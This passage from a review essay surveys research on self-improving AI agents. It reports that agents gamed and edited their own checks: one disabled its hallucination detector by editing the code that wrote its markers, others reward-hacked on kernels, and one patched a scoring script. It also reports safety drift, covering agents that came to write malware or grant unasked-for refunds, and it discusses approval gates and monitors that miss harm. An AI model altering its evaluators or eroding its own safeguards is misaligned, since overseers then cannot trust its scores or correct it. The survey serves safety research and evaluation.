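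The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them. They don't give rates for the two conditions. Hiding the functions wasn't enough here because the detector depended on markers written by code that the agents could edit. The researchers would have needed to protect that code as well as the detector.

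The archive's records let researchers trace the perfect score to a particular edit. But such records help only if somebody reads them, and a perfect score is an unusually good reason to do so. A cheat that raised an agent's score from 1.0 to 1.3 would have attracted less attention. A system that automatically released its top scorer would have released agent 114 instead of agent 96.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could make agents safer if the evaluator rewarded safety. A small trial of that idea, this experiment produced both a real improvement and a fake one. It also shows why a safety score should be based on more than a few tasks. With three tasks per agent, a single point on one task changes the average from 1.67 to 2.0, so the scores barely separated partial solutions from complete ones.

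### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to turn a failure into a proposed improvement, and the agents couldn't change them. The instructions were also specific to coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this part of the process editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including itself. The first meta agent had a very short instruction to modify any part of the code. It also had access to past results and the number of steps left.

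Getting better at fixing software probably also makes an agent better at editing its own code, but getting better at writing poetry may not. Letting the meta agent change too therefore matters most outside programming, because the system can then improve its editing skill separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over 100 steps, median scores across five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robotics. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0 on both. However, when the researchers adapted its fixed instructions by hand, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' scores were not statistically significantly different from these. The clearest benefit was therefore that nobody had to adapt the system to each new field.

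The researchers tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general by moving hyperagents from these two fields to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 steps. The best of these task agents reached a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with 0 for those produced by the original meta agent. The researchers also transferred each part of the hyperagents separately.

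| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| task agent only | 0.100 |
| meta agent only | 0.620 |
| both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that the improver itself had improved.

The comparison with zero is still misleading, because the first task agent scored 0 for not giving its answers in the required format. Some of the 0.630 therefore reflects fixing the format rather than learning to grade mathematics. The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the whole system keep evolving for 200 steps, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier evolution gave the system a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the score the system could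 eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues also report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps.

Some of what the meta agents invented could help an overseer. Without being told to, they wrote code to track scores across versions and saved their conclusions in a memory file. In one note, an agent recorded that version 66 had accepted 94% of the papers and attributed this to an overcorrection in version 65. Plain-language notes like this are easier to read than a long series of code changes, but because the agents write them, a reviewer would still have to check them against the code. A mistaken conclusion could also mislead every later version that reads it.

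#### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule initially chose parents at random, and the newest agent's version selected the next parents. In all five runs, agents replaced random choice within a few steps with a rule that combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few children, much like the rule people had written for the main experiments.

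The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random parent selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so keeping parent selection under human control did not measurably lower scores in this experiment.

An agent that controls this rule could favor its own descendants, even those that perform worse or resist correction. Zhang and colleagues describe evolved rules that reward performance, diversity and recent additions, and their examples contain no such favoritism. But their experiment compared performance and wasn't designed to detect agents that manipulate selection.

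#### The warning about audits

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. These warnings are about future systems, since runs of 100 or 200 steps are small enough for people to examine afterwards. The researchers mainly call for a public discussion about how much to trust such systems, and they don't propose a review method that would keep up with them.

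### Hidden tests in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², a system that makes it harder for an agent to benefit from gaming its tests. While a research agent works on a task, it sees a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. Only the private grade determines whether a rewritten agent replaces the current best. Every agent has the same budget for each task, so a new version can't win simply by using more resources.

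The research agents never see the private tests or grades, but the agent that rewrites the research agents reads the grades of earlier versions and can explore files from their evaluations. Over 99 proposals, it could gradually adapt the research agents to the private tests. The evolved agent's good results on outside benchmarks suggest that such adaptation doesn't explain most of its improvement.

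Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which is closely related to objective hacking, on a type of task that had not been used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that carry out operations on a graphics chip, and could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed gain remained.

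| Agent | Reward-hacking rate in 38 cases |
|---|---|
| first agent | 55% |
| best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| final agent | 32% |
| agent built by Weco's engineers | 39% |

The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyzes thousands of agent runs, calls reward hacking "a central failure mode" of systems that repeatedly optimize code, so a method that reduces it as a side effect would be valuable. But the sample is small. The percentages correspond to 21 cases for the first agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the engineers' agent, and the three-case difference between the last two could easily be chance. The test also measures results rather than motives, so a kernel that an agent expected to help may count the same as a deliberate trick.

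Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the decline. One plausible contributor is a line the system added to the final agent's prompts, reminding the language model that private data will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. If this reminder is responsible, the improvement may depend on the model working on the assumption that a hidden test exists. The system also added a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky high scores, but it never changed which solution the agent submitted.

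The final agent also altered part of its own evaluation. One task's private scoring script had a bug that made every test case fail whenever a single one failed, and the agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, which seems fair. However, the patch probably also helped the agent, since a solution with one error would no longer lose all its credit.

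The patch is worrying mainly because it shows that the agent could change the evaluator. Such a change is a critical step even when it corrects a mistake, and this one survived because the version containing it scored well. The same access might have allowed a harmful patch. A human reviewer would probably have approved the repair, but would also have learned that the agents could affect a test that was supposed to be beyond their control.

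Reviewing the finished agent is a poor substitute for reviewing its changes. Srikanth and colleagues describe the evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts improve performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier rewrites. A reviewer who sees only the final version would have to work out the purpose of code that its developers can't fully explain.

### What the agents could change and what people did

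The three systems gave agents different amounts of control, but in all of them, people did most of their work before or after the run.

| System | What the agents could change | What stayed fixed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | their own code, including tools, prompts and workflow | language models, benchmark, instructions for proposing improvements, parent selection and archive rules | set up the tests and sandbox, monitored scores and code changes, inspected logs |
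| Hyperagents | the same parts, plus the procedure for making improvements; parent selection in one experiment | language models, tasks, evaluator, number of steps and, in the main experiments, parent selection | set up the tests and sandbox, supervised the experiments, analyzed the changes |
| AIDE² | the research agent's code, including its search method, memory and choice of solution to submit; the final agent also patched a scoring script | language models, the agent proposing rewrites, tasks, budgets and the rule for keeping the best version | built the tasks and the proposing agent, analyzed the evolved agents |

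Both papers led by Jenny Zhang list "human oversight" among their safety precautions. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this meant monitoring the agents' performance and code changes and keeping records that people could review. People did not approve each change, and Zhang and colleagues state that the system evaluated its proposed modifications without human intervention.

The procedure in *Hyperagents* likewise has no step where a person approves a new version. Zhang and colleagues say they maintained human oversight throughout, and they list sandboxes, resource limits, predefined tests and complete logs as the specific measures. AIDE² also ran autonomously.

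Omitting a human approval gate was reasonable for research in sandboxes, where a bad agent could waste money but was unlikely to do much damage. Monitoring of the Darwin Gödel Machine found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents it produced, but this is weak evidence that they were safe, because the coding benchmarks weren't designed to reveal dangerous behavior. The experiments also can't show how well a human approval gate works, since none of them used one.

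Some of the problems they uncovered could have been prevented without a human gate. The researchers knew in advance that the markers mattered and had told the agents not to change them. A simple program could have rejected any edit to the code that wrote the markers, which would have stopped agent 114 however harmless its comments looked. Zhang and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest. This would protect only what the designers thought to make unmodifiable, and AIDE²'s designers may not have expected an agent to patch a scoring script.

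## Measurements of safety lost as agents evolve

Other researchers have let agents evolve and then tested their safety directly. They mainly looked for safety drift, a gradual loss of safe behavior without an outside attacker. Most found some loss, even in agents that had practiced only on harmless tasks. But they usually followed one agent at a time, and some of their largest figures depend heavily on how they chose the tests.

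### Four routes to a less safe agent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four parts of an agent that can evolve: its memory, model weights, workflow and tools.

To test the effect of memory, the researchers used SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench and noting which strategies worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without its notes but only 54.4% with them, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent with notes neither refused nor succeeded, apparently because it was willing to help but unable to.

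Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they earned. A service agent whose refunds had earned high ratings might offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested breathing deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions like these in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without a history. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its detector, these agents pursued a good score at the expense of the purpose behind it. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment doesn't show how often agents accumulate such misleading records.

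Absolute-Zero is a method that updates a model's weights by having the model set itself programming tasks and train on its attempts to solve them. All four models tested with it became less safe. Another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

The workflow experiment produced the largest rise in successful attacks. After 20 rounds of automatic optimization for programming tasks, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow only generates three answers and picks the best, but the selection step tended to select detailed answers, which favors working malware over a refusal. If the three attempts were independent and a refusal was never selected when there was an alternative, the refusal rate would fall to 0.363³,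 or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request probably resemble one another, so this can't be the whole explanation, but a selection step can remove refusals without any change to the model.

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second was riskier, such as unpacking an archive that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a more realistic example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

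### Gradual and sudden losses

Shao and colleagues also tested some agents repeatedly as they evolved. Two models that trained themselves gradually became less safe over 200 steps, much like the self-training system in Wang and colleagues' test of their trilemma.

A customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of conversation, its safety stayed about the same until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Nobody wrote this history by hand, which partly answers the objection to the 40 prepared cases. But the customers were simulated, and each check used only ten questions.

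In a third pattern, *alignment tipping*, small losses accumulate until they cross a threshold and safety collapses, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Regular tests can catch a steady decline early, but an agent that passes at round 50 may learn a bad rule at round 51. Overseers who test every ten rounds would therefore also need to inspect new memories as the agent writes them.

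### How much simple fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tested three short written warnings, two for memory problems and one for the workflow. They told agents to treat past experience as a reference rather than a rule, and they told the workflow's picker to consider safety. Each warning recovered only about a quarter of the safety the agents had lost.

| Problem | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | With a warning | Share of loss recovered |
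|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's notes | refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| misleading histories | safe actions | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% | 28% |
| optimized workflow | refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

After a model had trained itself, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

A warning worked much better when agents had to inspect outside code. The researchers hid malicious code in popular public projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Without a warning, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of 371 projects. Telling that model to check for danger raised its refusals to 69.0%. This test doesn't measure drift because the agent doesn't evolve before deciding whether to refuse.

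### Newer models on the same tests

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, again using 40 prepared histories in the same four fields. The table averages their results across the models.

| Field | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | With memory and a warning |
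|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Overall, unsafe responses rose from 12.5% to 66%. The warning reduced them to 53%, removing about a quarter of the increase, as in the earlier study. In sales, nearly half the newer models' responses were unsafe even without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found none. Because the two studies share several authors and a test design, their similar results are good evidence that the effect persists in newer models, but not that an independent team would find it.

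Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without memory, although each field had only ten cases. It was less safe with tools, reusing one unsafely in 40% of 25 cases, compared with a range of 24% to 56% across all the models. Liu and colleagues report that this rate was zero before evolution, but that follows from their definition, which counts a failure only if the agent reuses a stored tool. An agent that wrote equally dangerous code from scratch would also score zero. To measure the effect of evolution, they would have needed to compare agents that reused tools with agents that wrote new ones for the same task.

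The newer models also adopted between 82% and 95% of malicious projects. A warning cut the adoption rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that the same warning will still work.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, where some rewrote their own core instructions. The researchers tested models with and without one agent's rewritten instructions on 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive commands. They concluded that interacting on Moltbook may not have made the agents less safe. The evidence is weak because they tested only one agent's file after two days, but it is a counterexample to the idea that every self-modification erodes safety.

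### Ruling out other explanations

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should measure drift that occurs without an attacker separately from vulnerability to attacks. They don't think existing studies have established how common such drift is. They recommend giving the agent only harmless material to learn from, repeating a fixed set of safety tests as it changes, and recording which updates the system considered and kept. The SE-Agent experiment meets part of this standard, because the agent learned only from ordinary bug fixes and not from the later requests for malicious code.

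Another possible explanation for memory's effect is that it lengthens the prompt, since adding any text can make a model behave worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories from harmless web or household tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. For five of the models, they then replaced the memories with extra description in the instructions, keeping the prompt the same length.

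| Test (average of five models) | Harmful requests carried out without memories | With memories | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 41% | 53% | 43% |
| Household tasks | 23% | 30% | 23% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the effect. The control is imperfect because the extra text went into the instructions rather than where the memories had been. Still, the most likely cause is the content of the memories, which describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop.

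Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in Liu and colleagues' memory test, which involved misleading customer ratings, but it became less safe here. In the version of the experiment with a fixed memory, its rate of harmful actions rose from 17% to 23% on web tasks and from 30% to 39% on household tasks.

Some of the safety was lost because the agents became more skilled. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories taught the agent to format its output correctly. The agent had previously been safe because it couldn't complete the task. This is still a problem for anyone who deploys the agent, but it doesn't show that it became less cautious.

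Adding memories of refusals kept harmful actions down, even when the agent also remembered carrying out harmful requests. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A safety test that counted only harmful actions would not have measured this drop.

The self-training results have a more serious gap, because Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training but not with models trained for equally long on human-written tasks. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEABENCH* that earlier research found ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The decline may therefore come from further training in general, whoever chose the tasks. Two of the four Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which have not had the usual training in refusing harmful requests, so they had less safety to lose.

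### SEABench

Das and colleagues built SEABench to detect what they call endogenous misalignment, which occurs when an agent updates itself in response to ordinary requests and feedback, with no attacker involved, and the update later makes it less safe. Formally, the condition is J(A_K) < J(A_0), where A_0 is the original agent, A_K is the agent after K updates, and J is the expected share of tasks on which an agent follows the relevant safety rule.

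The agent works as a personal assistant to a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. Each of the 48 sequences has five tasks that encourage the agent to update itself and five later tasks that test its safety. In each sequence it can change only its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. A failure might be a privacy violation, an invented fact, a skipped confirmation or a rule applied in the wrong setting. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

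Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared each evolved agent with a copy that hadn't evolved. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, and the copies completed 35.7%. The evolved agents also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the copies broke none.

The zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. They kept only tests that the unevolved agent passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that the evolved agent failed and the unevolved one passed. This is a reasonable way to find examples of a problem, but it can't show how common the problem is.

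A less selective count includes every version of the tests that the search tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unevolved agents failed 833 (24.3%). By this measure, evolution made failures about a third more common. Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unevolved agent failed in 242. Even this difference may be too large, because the search was still looking for tests that evolved agents would fail. Many of the tests were also rewrites of one another, so the very small p-values that Das and colleagues report are hard to trust.

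Kimi K2.5 failed most often in the selected tests, at 61%, followed by Grok 4.3 at 41% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 30%. Changes to tools led to more failures (56%) than changes to instructions (39%) or memory (37%). Kimi K2.5 also rewrote the tests and judged all three models' answers, which makes the ranking of models less certain. None of the studies of evolving agents described here tested the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

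Das and colleagues tested only one safeguard, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. On 192 examples from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Harmful answers were unusually common in this sample. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for each harmful answer caught. The monitor caught only 55% of the failures that involved evolved tools, compared with about 90% for instructions and memory, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool it calls causes harm.

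### What happens in a population

The experiments on memory, self-training and SEABench followed agents that changed without competing to reproduce. In the terms of the Price equation, the experiments measured transmission but not selection. Research on archives of agents includes selection but seldom tests safety. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, describes coding agents that modify their own source code, but includes no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

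Competition alone doesn't fill this gap. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against one another for contracts and rewrote their own instructions became more likely to deceive clients. But each agent revised itself, and successful agents didn't replace unsuccessful ones.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied selection. They gave 20 agents hard arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In one market, each agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The system replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

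An agent that wrote 309 tokens per question, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that wrote fewer than 100 could survive indefinitely. By the last round, average length had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, but the surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent had information about how the market paid or whether its answers were correct, so none could have planned these changes.

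Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which the system chose at random which agents to use as parents and which to remove. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts therefore didn't cause the collapse, and may have counteracted it. When the market fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy reached 94%.

This is direct evidence that selection for one trait can destroy another that nobody meant to change, although accuracy at arithmetic isn't safety and few businesses would knowingly pay for wrong answers. Asking before deleting files also uses tokens, so selection for using fewer tokens might remove that habit too, but Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this. Selection doesn't always erode good behavior. They describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which cooperation increased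 over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among agents built on GPT-4o.

An archive can also preserve unsafe versions after the rules change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* using that system's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. Two language models repeatedly edited programs that check whether an action is permitted, to make them cheaper to run. A program could save money by reusing an earlier permission instead of checking again. After eight rounds, the researchers introduced permissions that could lapse without any change in the information the program had stored.

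The original program, which checked every time, remained correct. But in 22 of 48 runs, the system was still selecting an unsafe program at round 100, although each run's archive contained a correct one. It was ranking programs by scores from before the change. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules, the system selected a correct program in all 48 runs, although separate tests still found unsafe behavior in six.

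All 22 unsafe selections came from runs where GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing, and none came from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may depend heavily on the model. The selected programs hadn't drifted after the change, because the system kept the same ones throughout. Earlier optimization had removed a check that seemed unnecessary at the time, and the old scores did not show the consequences.

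## Tests of approval gates and of safety constraints that change with the agents

Detecting that an agent has become unsafe helps only if something then stops the unsafe version from spreading. Researchers have tested two ways to stop it: approval gates and safety constraints that change with the agents. These tests have mostly used single agents that edit their own prompts, tools or rules, with automatic checks instead of human reviewers.

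### How much one person can review

One person spending ten minutes on each change could review all 80 agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine run in about 13 hours. Sheth and colleagues give FunSearch as an example of a much longer search. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to evolve short programs, needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. Reviewing a million changes at the same pace would take one person about 83 years, working 2,000 hours a year.

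FunSearch's programs were candidate answers to a mathematical problem, so nobody needed to approve each one. If a population of agents ran for as long and made a million changes, one reviewer could read 12,000 of them in a year, or 1.2%, so the gate would need a good way to select which changes to send for review.

Asking for approval too often also makes each approval a less reliable check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them by reflex. It recommends blocking dangerous actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do.

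### Rules for choosing critical steps

A gate could use any of five rules to decide which steps a person should see.

| Send the step to a person if | Example it catches | Example it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| the change is large | a rewrite of the whole agent | a short edit that disables a detector |
| it touches a sensitive part | an edit to the evaluator | a new line in a prompt that discourages asking for help |
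| nobody can undo it | training that overwrites the only copy of the weights | harm that happens before the rollback |
| it adds permissions | first access to the internet | a harmful use of access the agent already has |
| the evaluator is unreliable | a change judged by an untested model | a fault that a usually reliable evaluator overlooks |

The length of an edit is easy to measure but a poor guide to its effect. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, uses the size of the gain instead. If a self-modification raises the score by a suspicious amount, the system holds it back for review. This might have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its detector, but it would miss smaller cheats. Cheating is a realistic concern, because agents in that system exploited lenient scorers four times.

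A more direct rule depends on which part of the agent an update changes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets agents edit only components on an approved list, and argues that edits to guidance and edits to the evaluator need different rules. Such a list can exclude useful changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would forbid current production systems from changing their own weights, and would require a person to review any new skill meant for healthcare, finance or law. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that a single update can change several parts. A gate should therefore list everything an update changes instead of giving it one label.

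A program can easily compare two permission files, but it can miss changes in authority that the files don't record. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from activation authority, which is the right of stored information to influence a later decision. If an agent copies a customer's email into its notes and a later version treats the notes as instructions, the email has gained activation authority although no permission file has changed.

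The other two rules have had the most direct test. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose that a change may go live without human approval only if the system has kept the old version and its operators have measured how well the evaluator agrees with a trusted one. On their platform at the software company Uniphore, prompts, tools and skills can change without approval under this rule, while weight updates need it.

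Wang and Qi tested two ways to undo changes to an agent in simulated airline customer service. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behavior, within normal variation. When the system instead wrote a new edit to reverse the old one, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than for an agent that had never changed.

Rollback also came too late for some customers. While a change was live, it altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, in both directions, and restoring the old prompt doesn't bring back a booking the agent has already cancelled. In a population, the changed version may also have had descendants before the rollback. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could return, because an attacker needs only one path that works.

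One automatic gate on the platform scored sets of training examples for diversity, with instructions to give lower scores to sets dominated by a few kinds of task. The version the company used returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the set was. Nobody had noticed, because the gate always returned a score and never reported an error. In nine of 37 configurations, imbalance had no effect on the score.

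A tester can detect this failure with little effort by removing the property that the gate is supposed to measure and checking whether the score changes. Wang and Qi got much better results when they replaced the general instruction with an explicit rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one kind of task made up more than half of the set.

The case for the full rule is still incomplete. Wang and Qi expected weaker evaluators to choose worse changes, and the evaluators seemed to follow that trend, but it wasn't statistically significant with 20 test tasks. They therefore couldn't say how reliable an evaluator has to be. They tested only prompt edits, and they considered ordinary mistakes but not agents that resist correction. Their rule would also allow a prompt edit to remove an agent's habit of asking before it deletes files, without human review, if the evaluator was reliable about task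 success and nobody had asked it to measure caution.

Using all five rules together would catch more but require more reviewing time. If each rule flagged a different 1% of a million steps, reviewers would have 50,000 changes to read, which would take one person just over four years.

### Statistical gates and the shrinking error budget

Automatic checks have to handle whatever people can't read. The simplest kind keeps a new version if it scores higher than the current one, so it sometimes accepts a version that was merely lucky. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's machine required with a statistical test. A change passes only if fresh test results make it unlikely that the new version is no better than the old one.

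Every such test can be wrong, and the chances add up over a long run. The operators therefore set an error budget, such as 5%, for the probability that the gate ever accepts a change that is no improvement. Each attempt spends part of the budget, whether or not the change passes. Since nobody may know how long the run will last, the parts have to shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds the total. In the original version of the method, attempt number k receives

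6δ / (π²k²)

where δ is the total budget. This works because the sum of 1/k² over all attempts is π²/6.

| Attempt | Error allowed, from a total of 5% | Paired tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 7,900 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 13,500 |
| 80 | 0.0005% | 18,200 |

In a paired test, the old and new versions attempt the same task. The last column shows how many pairs are enough for a simple statistical test to accept a real improvement of five percentage points at least 80% of the time, based on a formula from Wu and colleagues. Better tests need fewer pairs. But at the Darwin Gödel Machine's testing costs, running just the new version on 13,500 tasks would cost nearly $80,000.

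If operators limit the number of tests instead, the gate misses more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a simulated improvement and a maximum of 512 pairs. Their test would accept it 29% of the time at an error allowance of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at 0.045%, roughly what a tenth attempt receives. Even the best possible test would accept it only about 15% of the time. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a related theoretical conclusion, that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-evolution can go.

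A more cautious gate doesn't always improve results much. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation in 2,000 separate runs. A quick screening test let through at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of the runs, while the statistical gate let through none. But the statistical gate raised the average final score only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and it needed about nine times as many tests. A gate that allowed a 5% chance of error on each change also made no mistakes, and it needed slightly fewer tests than the statistical gate.

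*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflow. The tests used three benchmarks and two language models, and each run had 30 rounds. The table shows averages across the six combinations of benchmark and model.

| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain in points |
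|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine was safe mainly because it accepted almost nothing. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all runs. PACE gives each change its own error allowance instead of dividing one allowance among all changes. *PACE* (2026) reports that a variant that applied a correction across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

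TRUST, Gao and colleagues' own method, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously worse, instead of the chance of ever accepting one, so each accepted change lets the gate be less strict with the next. TRUST gained the most. The simplest gate came close, even though nearly half the changes it accepted were no improvement. An operator who cares only about the final score therefore loses little by accepting changes on weak evidence. Safety is different, because a harmful habit can survive in a lineage even if later improvements more than offset its effect on the score.

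TRUST's guarantee is also much weaker than its results. With the settings in this experiment, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by ten points or more. A loss of nine points doesn't count, so three such changes could lower the score by 27 points without breaking the guarantee. Wu and colleagues mention that statisticians have studied this kind of gradual decline in medical software and called it bio-creep.

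A statistical gate can also approve an unsafe agent even when it measures the score correctly. Given enough test tasks, the agent with the disabled detector would have passed any such gate, because its score really was higher. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the budget records in a protected layer that candidates can't rewrite, but they state that their method doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. A statistical gate can protect safety only if its operators include safety in what it tests.

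### Checking that a repair breaks nothing else

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks for side effects. When an agent fails, it writes itself a new rule. With the rule in force, the gate replays up to three failed cases and up to two in which the agent had done something well. It keeps the rule only if a failed case improves and nothing it measures gets noticeably worse.

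In 16 runs on office, command-line and customer-service tasks, the gate rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked, so a gate that checked only for the fix would have accepted them.

That is strong evidence for testing more than the intended improvement. However, the 55% applies only to rejected rules, so it doesn't show how often agents' repairs do damage overall. Some of the damage may also be due to chance, because an agent can behave differently on each attempt and the gate replays so few cases. Agents with the gate and its rules completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance.

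Rules that are harmless separately can also conflict when combined. Tayebati and colleagues therefore retest the whole set of active rules on the stored cases, which reveals problems that testing a single rule could not. A reviewer who approved changes one at a time would also need to test the approved changes together.

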